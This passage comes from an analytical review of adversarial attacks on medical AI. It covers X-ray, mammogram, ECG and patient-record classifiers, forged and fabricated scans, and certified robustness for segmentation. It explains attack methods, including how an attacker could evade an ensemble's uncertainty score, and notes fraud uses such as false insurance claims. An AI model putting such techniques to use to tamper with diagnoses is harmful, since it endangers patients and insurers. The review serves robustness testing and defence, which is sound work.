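The generator attack did the most damage in every column, but the attacks it was compared with were suspiciously weak. PGD lowered the single-disease ResNet's AUC by only about one point, although it left visible patterns on the films. In Ma and colleagues' tests, PGD defeated medical classifiers almost completely with changes too small to see. In three of the six columns, single-step FGSM did more damage than many-step PGD, which is one of the warning signs that Carlini and colleagues list. Pal and colleagues do not report the budgets or the number of steps.

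The generator attack was also far from the worst case. On the single-disease task, an attack succeeds if the classifier's score ends up on the wrong side of 0.5. If every attack had succeeded, every diseased film would have scored below every healthy one, and the AUC would have been 0. The paper doesn't report a success rate, but the AUC puts an upper limit on it. If attacks on diseased and healthy films succeeded equally often, at most 78% succeeded against DenseNet and at most 66% against ResNet.

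The films altered by the generator attack scored better than those from three other attacks on three measures of image similarity. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares local brightness, contrast and pattern, and identical images score 1. The generator attack scored 0.9080, compared with 0.8488 for Carlini–Wagner, 0.8124 for PGD and 0.5160 for FGSM. LPIPS measures the distance between network features, and identical images score 0. The generator attack scored 0.1670 and the others between 0.2397 and 0.8054. FID compares two whole collections of images, and lower is better. The generator attack scored 51.23 and the others between 62.58 and 145.55.

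These comparisons also depend on the unreported budgets. An image that differs from the original by at most one grey level usually has an SSIM very close to 1, so a PGD attack with a small budget would probably have scored higher than the generator on similarity. Pal and colleagues acknowledge that none of the three scores directly measures whether the signs of disease remain.

The defence results appear to be for EfficientNet on the many-disease task, because the figures without a defence match that column.

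| Attack | No defence | Gaussian smoothing | JPEG compression | Training with 50% adversarial films | Training with 75% adversarial films |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.5232 | 0.5360 | 0.5246 | 0.5681 | 0.5813 |
| PGD | 0.4959 | 0.5118 | 0.5329 | 0.5769 | 0.5985 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.5080 | 0.5120 | 0.5247 | 0.5749 | 0.5991 |
| Generator | 0.4441 | 0.4578 | 0.4646 | 0.4937 | 0.5362 |

Smoothing and compression barely helped. The best defence against the generator attack raised the AUC to 0.5362, close to chance and far below the 0.7989 on unaltered films. Pal and colleagues added pre-made adversarial films to the training data, whereas the adversarial training described earlier keeps generating new ones against the current model. They do not report how the retrained classifiers performed on unaltered films, or whether they ran the attacks again on each defended model. If they reused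 the altered films, an adaptive attacker could probably push these figures lower.

### The clinician's readings

According to the abstract, the clinical interpretation stayed the same for 95.9% of the altered single-disease films and 73.8% of the multi-disease ones. This is the paper's most important evidence because it bears directly on whether the alterations changed the diagnosis, but the description of the reader study has very little detail.

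Pal and colleagues refer to "the clinician", which suggests a single reader. They do not give the number of films, so we can't tell how precise the percentages are. The 95.9% of readings that were unchanged could be 47 of 49 films, with a 95% confidence interval of about 86% to 99%, or 470 of 490, with an interval of about 94% to 97%. The 73.8% appears only in the abstract.

The paper does not mention blinding either. A reader who knows the original diagnosis, or has the original film alongside, is more likely to call the interpretation unchanged. The paper does not report how well readers agreed, and it lists the need for several radiologists and a formal analysis of agreement among its limitations.

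On the remaining films (4.1% of the single-disease ones and 26.2% of the multi-disease ones), the clinician saw something different after the attack. These films cannot simply count as classifier failures. In the multi-disease task, the attack succeeds when the classifier stops reporting every disease on the film's label, and one way to achieve that is to erase the diseases from the image, which would make the classifier's new answer correct.

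But they cannot simply count as correct answers, because the clinician may have noticed a new finding unrelated to the classifier's answer, or may have changed their mind about an X-ray that still shows the same disease.

To identify candidates for genuine adversarial examples, a tester would need both the clinician's reading and the classifier's answer for each film. Suppose an attack on 1,000 films changes the classifier's answer on 600 and the clinician's reading on 262. The number of candidates could be anywhere from 338, if all 262 are among the 600, to 600, if none are. The tester would also have to recalculate the AUC using only the films on which the clinician's reading didn't change.

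Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *RoentMod*, ran a much fuller reader study for a different purpose. Their tool adds a chosen disease to a real chest X-ray to test whether classifiers confuse one disease with another. Two readers each judged 400 edited films without knowing which disease the tool had tried to add. A second round used 1,008 films, half of them real. Both readers judged 208 of these, and their agreement was moderate to high for most findings, but not for fluid in the lungs, emphysema or real cases of pneumonia. For these conditions, a changed reading is weak evidence that the film has changed.

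The readers also found diseases that nobody had requested. When the tool added fluid in the lungs, they saw an enlarged heart on 92% of the films, which makes some medical sense because heart failure often causes the fluid. But they also saw one on 35% to 50% of the films edited to show each of the other diseases. Radiologists found 93% of the edited films realistic in the first round, so an image generator can alter a diagnosis without any attacker, even when the film looks realistic to radiologists.

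Another problem is that a reader who sees two versions of a film may recognise the second. *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* describes a design that avoids this. Ten radiologists read the same 720 mammography exams, with each exam blurred to a different degree for each radiologist. A similar study of attacks could show each reader only one version of each film, either the original or the altered one.

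### Damage from the generator itself

Every altered film in the experiment by Pal and colleagues had been encoded, noised and decoded. Any of these steps can remove detail that the classifier needs, even if the attacker does not change the prompt. Pal and colleagues compared attacked films with untouched originals, so their results do not separate the effect of the attack from the effect of the generator.

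The missing control is to pass each X-ray through the same generator, with the same amount of noise and an ordinary prompt, and measure the AUC again. If the AUC fell from 0.79 to 0.75 after this step and to 0.39 after the attack, the attack would account for nearly all of the drop. If this step alone lowered it to 0.45, the classifier's main weakness would be to poor copies of X-rays. The attacker also picks from many random versions of each X-ray, so a second control should generate as many versions without adjusting the prompt and pick from them in the same way.

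Bertrand and Cardei (2026), in *A Diagnostic Gap Framework for Evaluating Reconstruction Fidelity in Weakly Supervised Mammography*, show how much the first control can matter. They passed 520 cropped images of breast lesions through several generators, without an attack, then gave the outputs to classifiers trained on ordinary images. When a diffusion model regenerated much of each image (a strength of 0.5), the AUC for classifying masses as malignant or benign fell from 0.802 to 0.461. The lower AUC is worse than chance and within the range that Pal and colleagues report for their attack on the single-disease task.

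At the mildest setting, 0.05, the AUC for all lesions was almost unchanged, but the predicted label flipped on 26.5% of the images. Bertrand and Cardei found the same pattern with two more faithful generators and attribute those flips to borderline cases. Counting flipped labels could therefore overstate the number of successful attacks.

The chest X-rays of Pal and colleagues had an LPIPS of 0.167 and an SSIM of 0.908. Their LPIPS lies between those of the two faithful generators in the mammography study (at most 0.078) and that of the diffusion model at its gentlest setting (0.263). The AUC for malignancy hardly changed at either end of that range, so the attack was probably responsible for most of the fall in AUC on chest X-rays. This comparison is rough because the images, classifiers and generators all differ between the two studies.

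Direct evidence of the generator's own effect would be easy to collect. If Pal and colleagues had also shown the clinician some copies made without an attack, the results would indicate how many of the changed readings (26.2%) came from the generator. *Adapting Pretrained Vision-Language Foundational Models to Medical Imaging Domains* (2022) had already passed chest X-rays through Stable Diffusion's encoder and decoder without an attack, and compared both the images and a classifier's internal features before and after. In *MedVAE* (2025), three radiologists scored reconstructed chest X-rays next to the originals for fidelity, artefacts and preservation of diagnostic features.

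### Forged and fabricated scans

Some researchers deliberately alter images to change the diagnosis. *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021) trained image generators to insert cancerous tissue into normal mammograms and to remove it from those of patients with cancer. It then tested a classifier on forged versions of 363 images that the classifier had read correctly. The classifier changed its answer on 251 of them (69.1%), including 42 of the 44 images with cancer removed and 209 of the 319 with cancer inserted.

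This figure is not comparable with the error rates in earlier sections. When someone erases a tumour from a mammogram, the patient still has cancer, but the image no longer shows it. If the forgery is thorough, no radiologist or classifier, however robust, could find the tumour in that image.

Zhou and colleagues asked five breast imaging specialists, one still in training, to mark 436 images, half of them forged, as real, fake or unsure. The readers caught between 29% and 71% of the forgeries. The reader who caught 71% also recognised 94% of the real images, so the high score did not come from calling everything fake. The readers then viewed 100 pairs of real and forged images and were tested again on new ones. One reader's detection rate rose from 51% to 65%, but that reader's recognition of real images fell from 65% to 49%. The least experienced reader got worse at spotting forgeries.

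Zhou and colleagues did not ask for a diagnosis, so their detection rates of 29% to 71% do not show whether the alterations changed clinicians' diagnoses. Pal and colleagues asked only for a diagnosis, and their 95.9% figure does not show whether a radiologist would notice the tampering.

Wholly fabricated scans differ from altered ones because they have no original patient and no earlier diagnosis to preserve. RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a study of such images in the journal *Radiology*. Seventeen radiologists from 12 centres in six countries took part. According to the study's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*, they first assessed 154 X-rays of various body parts, half of them made by GPT-4o, without knowing the purpose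 of the study. Only seven of the 17 noticed that some were artificial. Once they knew this, they sorted real from fake with 75% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. On a second set of 110 chest X-rays, half of them from a specialised generator, their accuracy was 70%.

According to JUCM, an urgent care journal, the radiologists' diagnostic accuracy was about 92% on both real and fabricated images. A fabricated X-ray can therefore show its intended disease convincingly. This result does not measure a classifier's robustness, because a classifier that finds a fracture in a fabricated image of a fracture is working correctly.

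A fraudster would often have a better chance of fooling radiologists by altering a real chest X-ray than by generating one from text. *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches using general-purpose generators from OpenAI and Google. Four radiologists identified 56.1% of the X-rays generated from text alone as artificial, but only 34.0% of those made by adding disease to a real, normal X-ray. They also wrongly called 7.6% of real X-rays artificial. These rates may not hold in a clinic, because 80% of the X-rays in the study were artificial.

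Wang and colleagues showed the radiologists each artificial film they had missed next to a real film of the same disease, and the radiologists picked out the artificial one about 80% of the time. An insurer would rarely have such a pair. Finlayson and colleagues discussed comparing a claim with the patient's earlier X-rays, but this may not help either if the forger started from one of those X-rays and kept the patient's anatomy. The press release recommends attaching a cryptographic signature when the scanner takes the image, so that an insurer or hospital can check where the file came from.

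## Electrocardiograms and health records

A limit on pixel changes suits X-rays fairly well because all pixels share one scale and a small change to any of them is hard to see. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity as a line over time. Its points also share one scale, but small jagged changes to the line are easy to see. The fields of a patient record have different scales. Researchers therefore had to redefine the perturbation set for both ECGs and patient records.

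### Heart traces and smooth attacks

In *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack* (*Nature Medicine*, 2020), Han, Hu and colleagues attacked a network that reads single-lead traces like those from a smartwatch. The figures here come from their 2019 preprint, *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*. They used 8,528 public recordings, each labelled as normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke), another rhythm or noise. The network, a winning entry in a 2017 competition, had an accuracy of 88%.

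Ordinary PGD left square-edged jumps on the ECG traces, which real heartbeats do not produce. Because PGD moves every point by a full step, neighbouring points can end up at opposite limits of the perturbation budget. This looks like faint grain in a photograph but is easy to see on an ECG trace.

Han and colleagues therefore allowed only smooth alterations:

altered trace = x + average over kernels of (θ ⊛ K)

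Here θ is the raw alteration and K is a kernel, a bell-shaped set of weights that add up to 1. The operation ⊛ replaces each point of θ with a weighted average of that point and its neighbours. The five kernels covered 5 to 19 points, or about 17 to 63 milliseconds.

PGD then adjusts θ with the averaging already in place, which works better than smoothing a finished attack because averaging can remove rapid changes. The narrowest kernel has weights of about 0.05, 0.24, 0.40, 0.24 and 0.05. If θ alternates between +10 and −10 from one point to the next, averaging shrinks it to about ±0.2. If θ stays at +10 for five points in a row, the middle point keeps its full value. PGD therefore settles on slow waves that survive the averaging.

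A weighted average of numbers between −10 and +10 also lies between −10 and +10, so every smooth perturbation was already within the ordinary budget. The new perturbation set is smaller and more realistic, and robust accuracy on it must be at least as high as under the ordinary budget.

The attack changed the diagnosis on 74% of the test traces that the network had classified correctly, so accuracy under attack was at most about 23%. For traces with atrial fibrillation, the target label was "normal", an error that could leave a patient untreated.

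Two specialists then compared 250 pairs of original and altered traces. On average, they judged that both traces belonged to the same class in 246.5 pairs, so changed diagnoses explain very little of the 74%. As with the altered chest X-rays, they saw each pair together, which makes them more likely to put both traces in the same class. *ECGadv* (2019) reports a smaller but better-designed test of a different smooth attack. Cardiologists labelled 12 original traces and 36 altered versions in shuffled order, and gave every altered trace the same label as its original.

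The specialists in Han and colleagues' study also tried to tell altered traces from real ones. They succeeded 95% of the time with ordinary PGD and 62% of the time with the smooth attack. The smooth traces are hard to spot, but the preprint's description of them as "indistinguishable" is a little strong.

The alteration does not have to be exact to cause an error. When Han and colleagues added random noise to successful alterations and smoothed them again, the network still misclassified 87.6% of the traces. Every trial started from an alteration that already worked, so this does not mean that ordinary noise would cause the same errors.

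According to Medical Xpress' *Deep learning electrocardiogram devices found to be susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020), the researchers acknowledged that a hacker would struggle to alter data from a real device in this way. This difficulty matters less for the other motives Han and colleagues mention, false insurance claims and biased clinical trials, because the attacker may already have the file.

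### An ensemble of dissimilar networks

An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks. Averaging alone gives limited protection, because attacks often transfer between networks that have learned similar features. In *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, Wiedeman and Wang (2024) trained the three networks in each ensemble to differ from each other.

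They did this with two methods, decorrelation and Fourier partitioning. Decorrelation adds a penalty during training if a linear formula can predict the new network's late-layer features from those of the networks trained before it. Fourier partitioning gives the first network the whole trace and gives the other two networks separate frequency bands. Decorrelation added only about 10 minutes to roughly six hours of training per network, and partitioning added almost no time.

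The ensemble also produces an uncertainty score so that a clinician can review doubtful traces. The score measures how much the three networks disagree, and is calculated as the entropy (spread) of their averaged answer minus the average entropy of their separate answers. It is zero when all three give the same 50–50 answer and highest when each is certain of a different rhythm.

The table shows results for the smooth attack on the data that Han and colleagues used. Their budget was ε = 10. "Uncertainty accuracy" is the share of traces on which the ensemble is either right and certain or wrong and uncertain, averaged over all cut-offs for "certain".

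| Ensemble | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, ε = 10 | Accuracy, ε = 50 | Uncertainty accuracy, ε = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.8% | 68.9% | 3.3% | 18.6% |
| Decorrelated and partitioned | 85.6% | 67.1% | 3.9% | 66.4% |
| Adversarially trained | 83.4% | 79.5% | 59.2% | 61.0% |
| Decorrelated and adversarially trained | 80.1% | 77.4% | 62.4% | 59.8% |

Decorrelation with partitioning hardly changed how often the attack succeeded, but it made the ensemble much better at flagging its errors. The score of 66.4% is less impressive than it looks, because an ensemble with 3.9% accuracy would score about 96% by labeling every trace uncertain.

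Adversarial training kept far more answers correct on these traces, but on a second dataset, with 12 leads and nine classes, it cut accuracy on unaltered traces from 80.3% to 58.4%. Decorrelation with partitioning did not reduce that accuracy. Under the weakest smooth attack on the second dataset, the decorrelated and partitioned ensemble classified 24.4% of traces correctly, compared with 29.1% for the ordinary ensemble.

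Wiedeman and Wang designed their attack to change the ensemble's answer but not to evade its uncertainty score. The attack stepped against each of the three networks in turn, pushing each away from the correct rhythm without specifying a wrong one. The networks could therefore end up with different wrong answers, and the score detects such disagreement. An attacker who also wanted to evade the score would choose one wrong rhythm, push all three networks towards it and add a penalty for disagreement. A similar penalty defeated the detectors of manipulated medical images.

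The attack also took only 20 steps, so each network in the ensemble received six or seven, whereas Han and colleagues used up to 60 against a single network. At ε = 10 the ordinary ensemble lost only about 18% of its correct answers, compared with 74% for the single network. Wiedeman and Wang conclude that several networks are harder to fool than one, which is probably true, but a weaker attack on the ensemble would produce the same pattern. They also write in places that the attacks targeted only one network of each ensemble. If so, the test was partly a transfer attack.

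### Why one budget fails for a patient record

Take an invented patient, a man aged 62 with a creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly. Laboratories use it to calculate an estimated filtration rate, or eGFR. For men with creatinine above 0.9, the widely used 2021 equation is

eGFR = 142 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.2 × 0.9938^age

which gives 52. His billing code is N18.31, chronic kidney disease stage 3a, which covers values from 45 to 59.

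If a tester lets every field change by up to 1, changing the patient's age to 63 or eGFR to 53 would hardly matter, but raising creatinine to 2.5 would mean an eGFR of 28 and severe disease. The usual remedy is to rescale each field to run from 0 to 1 and allow changes of, say, 5%. If ages run from 18 to 98, the attacker can then make the patient four years younger, which nobody could do in practice because his date of birth is on file. The attacker can't change a yes-or-no billing code, the field a dishonest doctor could alter most easily, because going from 0 to 1 uses the whole range.

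Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, therefore add a set of rules Ω to the size limit:

S(x) = { x + δ : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ satisfies Ω }

The rules state which fields are fixed, what range each field has, whether it takes whole numbers or categories, and how fields depend on each other. For the patient above, they would sort altered records like this:

| Age | Creatinine | eGFR | Code | Could the record exist? | Could the billing doctor enter it? |
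|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 1.5 | 52 | Stage 3a | No, the eGFR would be 54 | No, the date of birth is fixed |
| 62 | 1.9 | 52 | Stage 3a | No, the eGFR would be 39 | No, software calculates the eGFR |
| 62 | 1.9 | 39 | Stage 3a | Yes, codes can lag behind tests | Only with access to the sample or laboratory system |
| 62 | 1.5 | 52 | Stage 3b | Yes, but 3b means 30 to 44 | Yes, though an insurer could spot it |
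| 62 | 1.5 | 52 | Stage 3, unspecified | Yes | Yes, and nothing contradicts it |

Even if a record is possible, whether an attacker can enter it depends on who the attacker is. An attacker may also not know about features that the system calculates internally, as Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) point out in *TabularBench*, a benchmark for models that read tables.

A record can be consistent without being an adversarial example. If a model predicts a higher risk of death at a creatinine of 1.9, it may be responding correctly to a false number, like a classifier given a mammogram with the tumour erased. A tester who wants to find the model's own errors should change creatinine by no more than the few percent it varies between tests on the same patient.

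Attacks that ignore such rules produce implausible or contradictory records. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) reports an attack on a diabetes prediction model that raised one patient's body mass index from around 30 to 67. Another attack, on criminal-justice data, changed a man's age from 80 to 18 but left his age category at "Greater than 45". A review, *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), found that 33 of 53 studies considered which fields an attacker can change, but only 13 also considered both the format of fields and the relationships between them.

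### Attacks on clinical records

Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018) ran an early attack on hospital data in *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks*. Their network predicted death in hospital from 19 vital signs and laboratory values over 48 hours, with an AUC of 0.91. The 37,559 records came from MIMIC-III, a public intensive-care database. They wanted to find the measurements where a mistake would do the most damage, so their attack penalised total change, which favours altering few entries.

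For more than half of the patients, the attack changed the prediction from survival to death by altering about 27 of 912 entries (3%), none by more than 15% of its range. Changing predictions from death to survival was harder. Sodium was the most sensitive measurement for changes from survival to death, and creatinine was the most sensitive for the reverse.

Sun and colleagues state that they did not enforce strict constraints, and their penalty may even make the altered records less consistent. Three of the 19 measurements, blood acidity (pH), carbon dioxide and bicarbonate, are linked by a chemical equation. With bicarbonate at 24 and carbon dioxide at 40, the pH is 7.40. If carbon dioxide rises to 50 and bicarbonate stays the same, the pH must fall to about 7.30. Because the penalty favors changing few entries, the attack may raise carbon dioxide alone, producing values that cannot occur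 together in blood. The 3% figure therefore shows that the network is sensitive, but not how many patients have a feasible altered record.

*SurvAttack* (2024) describes a black-box attack on models that predict how long patients will survive. The attack chooses changes to a record partly for their clinical similarity to the original, which is a step towards feasibility.

*Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (Liu, 2025) went much further, using 247 medical rules to limit which patient records the attacks could try. It tested a system that chooses health-survey questions one at a time and then predicts whether the person will die within four years. Attack success rates ranged from 33.08% with FGSM to 64.70% with AutoAttack. Liu is a single independent researcher, and some of the rules would exclude real patients. One caps systolic blood pressure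 at 140 for people under 60, although many have higher readings. Another requires high glucose in anyone with diabetes, which excludes patients whose treatment is working. Rules that are too strict hide failures, because the attacks never try the records they exclude.

The most careful clinical figures come from Simonetto and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the chest X-ray experiment with 18 labels. They used WiDS, a dataset of 91,713 intensive-care patients with 186 fields and about 30 rules. Their gradient attack, CAPGD, subtracts a penalty for broken rules from the loss and halves its step size when progress stalls. After each step, it recalculates any field that a formula determines, as the eGFR example would require. If CAPGD fails on a record, they run a genetic search called MOEVA, which combines and mutates a population of altered records and selects those that mislead the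 model with small changes and few broken rules.

The table shows the share of deaths that each network still predicted. CPGD is an older gradient attack that also takes the rules into account.

| Network | No attack | CPGD | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAPGD, then MOEVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabNet | 79.7% | 76.0% | 10.2% | 13.9% | 5.3% |
| TabTransformer | 75.5% | 75.2% | 48.0% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| VIME | 72.3% | 71.5% | 51.4% | 59.4% | 50.3% |
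| RLN | 77.5% | 77.3% | 61.8% | 67.7% | 60.9% |
| STG | 77.6% | 77.5% | 65.1% | 68.8% | 63.8% |

A hospital that tested TabNet with CPGD would have reported a robust accuracy of 76.0%, when the true figure is at most 5.3%. TabNet also had the highest accuracy without an attack, so a hospital choosing by that measure would have picked the least robust of the five models. The WiDS rules cover only part of what a clinician would call feasible. They are all linear, so they cannot express an equation like the one for eGFR.

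Adversarial training raised TabNet's score under the combined attack from 5.3% to 58.4%, but this may not be a real improvement. Its score without an attack also rose, from 79.7% to 98.4%, although adversarial training usually lowers accuracy. The test covers only patients who died, so a model that predicted death for everyone would score 100% under any attack. Adversarial training probably made TabNet predict death more often. The gains for TabTransformer (45.9% to 65.1%) and RLN (60.9% to 66.6%) are more believable, because their scores without an attack hardly changed.

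The team's other datasets cover loans, phishing links and botnet traffic rather than clinical data, and *TabularBench* adds malware. The botnet results are still a warning to clinical testers that a model can withstand one attack and fail under another. CAPGD did not lower the accuracy of any of the five networks on that dataset, but MOEVA cut TabNet's from 96.1% to 0%.

### Tree-based risk models

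Many risk models for health records use random forests or boosted trees, such as those built with XGBoost, instead of neural networks. Simonetto and colleagues note that these tree models often do better on tables. Each decision tree sorts patients by thresholds, such as "creatinine above 1.55", until each patient reaches an endpoint, or leaf, with a fixed number. The model then adds or averages the numbers from many trees.

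Its output is therefore flat between thresholds and jumps at each one. This has the same effect as gradient masking, even if nobody has added a defence. A tester who forced a gradient-based test onto such a model would measure robust accuracy equal to ordinary accuracy, whatever the model's weaknesses.

Suppose a model calls a patient high-risk if the total score is above 0. One tree adds 0.4 if creatinine is above 1.55, and another adds 0.3 if it is below 1.45. A patient with a creatinine of 1.5 has a score of −0.3, and the attacker can change creatinine by up to 0.1. The gradient at 1.5 is zero, but raising creatinine to 1.56 brings the score to +0.1 and changes the prediction to high-risk.

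Tree models have no usable gradients, so an attacker has to either work from the model's outputs, as MOEVA can, or prepare altered records on a neural network and transfer them to the tree model. Like all attacks, these give only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

Trees also make exact answers possible because there are only finitely many cases to check. In the example, creatinine can be below 1.45, between 1.45 and 1.55, or above 1.55, and the tester can check all three. Another patient, who starts at −0.5, scores −0.2, −0.5 and −0.1 in the three cases. All are below 0, which proves that no permitted change alters the model's answer.

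But the number of cases grows quickly. With 20 fields and four thresholds within reach in each, there are 5^20 combinations, or about 95 trillion. Mixed-integer programming avoids checking them one by one by representing each leaf as a yes-or-no variable and ruling out whole groups of combinations at once. It can also verify small neural networks, but it can be slow for large models. A faster method finds the worst reachable leaf of each tree separately and adds up their values. For the second patient this gives −0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3 = +0.2, so the method can't certify a safe answer, because it has combined two leaves that require creatinine to be both high and low.

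Exact verification can also enforce feasibility rules. For the 62-year-old man, an eGFR below 45 is equivalent to a creatinine above about 1.70. The tester can replace every eGFR threshold with the matching creatinine threshold, so that the verifier's search never includes an impossible pair of values.

Published attack figures provide little evidence about such models. Simonetto and colleagues tested only neural networks in both papers, and He and colleagues left out XGBoost because their attacks need gradients.

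## Guaranteed robustness for medical image segmentation

Exact checks work for small tree models, but according to *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025), existing exact methods do not scale to segmentation networks. These networks label every pixel of an image, for example as lung, heart or background, so a chest film of 512 by 512 pixels needs 262,144 labels at once. The usual substitute for an exact check is randomised smoothing, which gives a guarantee with a small, stated chance of being wrong.

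### Voting on noisy copies

Smoothing is easiest to explain with a classifier that labels a film healthy or diseased. The tester makes many copies of the film and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of each copy. The classifier labels each copy, and the most common label becomes the output. The noise, the classifier and the vote form the smoothed model. The certificate applies only to this smoothed model, so a hospital that runs the original network on the original film gets no guarantee.

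An attacker who alters the film by δ moves the centre of this cloud of noisy copies. The distance it moves is the alteration's Euclidean size ‖δ‖, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. If that distance is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the vote cannot change much. Suppose the classifier answers "healthy" on a share p of all possible noisy copies. From the proof that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019, it follows that the share after the alteration is at least

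Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. "Healthy" keeps its majority while this share stays above one half, which gives the certified radius

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 1 and p = 0.75, the radius is 0.67. At worst, an alteration of size 0.3 could lower the share from 75% to 65%, and one of size 0.67 could lower it to 50%.

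The tester can run only finitely many copies, so they estimate p from a sample and use a cautious lower bound. If all 100 copies agree, p could still be as low as 0.933, because a model with that p would produce 100 matching answers about once in a thousand tries. A unanimous vote therefore supports a radius of 1.5σ with 100 copies and 3.8σ with 100,000, both at 99.9% confidence. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) used 10,000 to 100,000 copies per image to certify classifiers of everyday photographs.

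Stronger noise gives a larger radius for the same p. But it also hides the anatomy, which lowers p.

### A vote for every pixel

*Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) extended randomized smoothing to segmentation by overcoming two obstacles. First, one unstable pixel could ruin the certificate for the whole image, because the image's radius is the smallest radius of any pixel. Second, errors could accumulate over many tests. If each of 262,144 tests has a 0.1% chance of error, the method could wrongly certify an average of up to about 262 pixels per image.

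To handle unstable pixels, the SegCertify algorithm certifies a pixel only if the votes show that p exceeds a threshold τ, and otherwise abstains, leaving the pixel unlabeled. All certified pixels share the radius σΦ⁻¹(τ), which is 0.67σ for τ = 0.75.

To allow for the number of tests, SegCertify requires stronger evidence for each pixel. For a single pixel, 89 of 100 matching votes are enough to conclude that p is above 0.75 with a 0.1% risk of error. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides that risk by the number of pixels, which raises the threshold to 97 votes. SegCertify can also use Holm's correction, which starts with the pixels that have the strongest votes and lowers the threshold as more pixels pass. Once 90% of the film's pixels have passed, 96 votes are enough for the next one.

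These corrections cause many unnecessary abstentions. A pixel that keeps its label on 95% of noisy copies is well above the threshold but gets 97 or more votes out of 100 only about a quarter of the time. More copies would reduce these abstentions but take longer to process, and SegCertify already needed about 93 seconds with 100 copies for one street scene of 1024 by 2048 pixels.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing*, found that the predicted labels of unstable pixels often switch between related classes, such as "car" and "truck". Their method certifies such a pixel as "vehicle" instead of abstaining. A medical version might certify "bone" where a network's predictions switch between clavicle and rib.

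### Certified outlines of lungs, hearts and clavicles

Laousy, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation*, present their work as the first to certify medical segmentation. They used three collections of chest X-rays, one of skin lesions and one of colonoscopy images, ranging from 138 to 2,694 images. They used a diffusion model to remove most of the noise from a noisy copy of each image before the segmentation network processed it, as Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues had done for classifiers. They did not retrain the diffusion model, which had learned from everyday photographs, on medical images.

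They used 100 noisy copies of each image, with a threshold of 0.75 and a 0.1% risk of error per image. The table shows their results for the ResUNet++ network on 247 chest X-rays, a fifth of which they kept for testing. The scores are Dice scores, a measure of overlap equal to twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas.

| Noise σ | Certified radius | Lungs | Heart | Clavicles | Pixels abstained |
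|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 8% |
| 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.28 | 12% |

SegCertify without the denoiser scored close to zero at the highest noise level. This comparison overstates the denoiser's advantage, because the networks used with SegCertify were trained only at a noise level of 0.25. At that level, SegCertify did slightly better than the new method.

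A certificate guarantees that a label will not change, but not that it is correct. On another X-ray collection, the DeepLabV2 network abstained on just 11% of pixels, but its certified lung score at the largest radius was only 0.04, which means its outline of the lungs was almost useless.

The denoiser could also introduce errors. *Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models* (Laousy, Araujo and colleagues, 2023), a companion paper on street scenes and everyday photographs, shows that running the denoiser step by step removed a flower pot and a person who was reading from a photograph. Running it once per copy worked better, and the medical study's main results also use a single step. But if the denoiser removed a small tumour from most copies, the smoothed model could certify an outline that omits the tumour.

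### Why the clavicles lose most

Noise changes labels mainly near edges, and most of the pixels in a thin structure are near an edge. Suppose a clavicle is a strip of 150 by 20 pixels and a lung is a block of 300 by 130. If the model abstains on a five-pixel border just inside each structure's edge, the clavicle loses 53% of its area and the lung loses 11%. Counting the abstained pixels as missed, the Dice score is 0.64 for the clavicle and 0.94 for the lung, even though every label the model gave was correct.

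The denoiser makes this worse because it accepts only images of 256 by 256 pixels. The film has to be shrunk to half its width for denoising and then enlarged again, and at the smaller size the clavicle is only 10 pixels wide. The companion paper calls this rescaling the method's main limitation. On street scenes at the lowest noise level, certified accuracy rose from 58% to 78% when the segmentation network also worked on smaller images, close to the denoiser's input size.

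The clavicle score also depends on how the tester treats abstained pixels. Laousy and colleagues write that their certified Dice ignores the abstain class. This could mean either that an abstained pixel inside a structure still counts as missed, as in a similar overlap score that Fischer and colleagues use, or that the tester removes abstained pixels from the comparison. Under the second reading, the clavicle in the example scores a perfect 1.0 even though less than half of it is certified.

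On a film of this size, an overall abstention rate of 12% is about 31,000 pixels, or five times the area of two such clavicles. The abstentions could therefore include most of both bones or hardly any of them. It would be more useful to report what share of each structure the model certified correctly.

Neither scoring method gives a true worst case, because the certificate does not cover abstained pixels. An attacker may be able to turn some of them into confident wrong labels, such as a false stretch of bone, which would lower the score further.

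### What a radius of 0.67 covers

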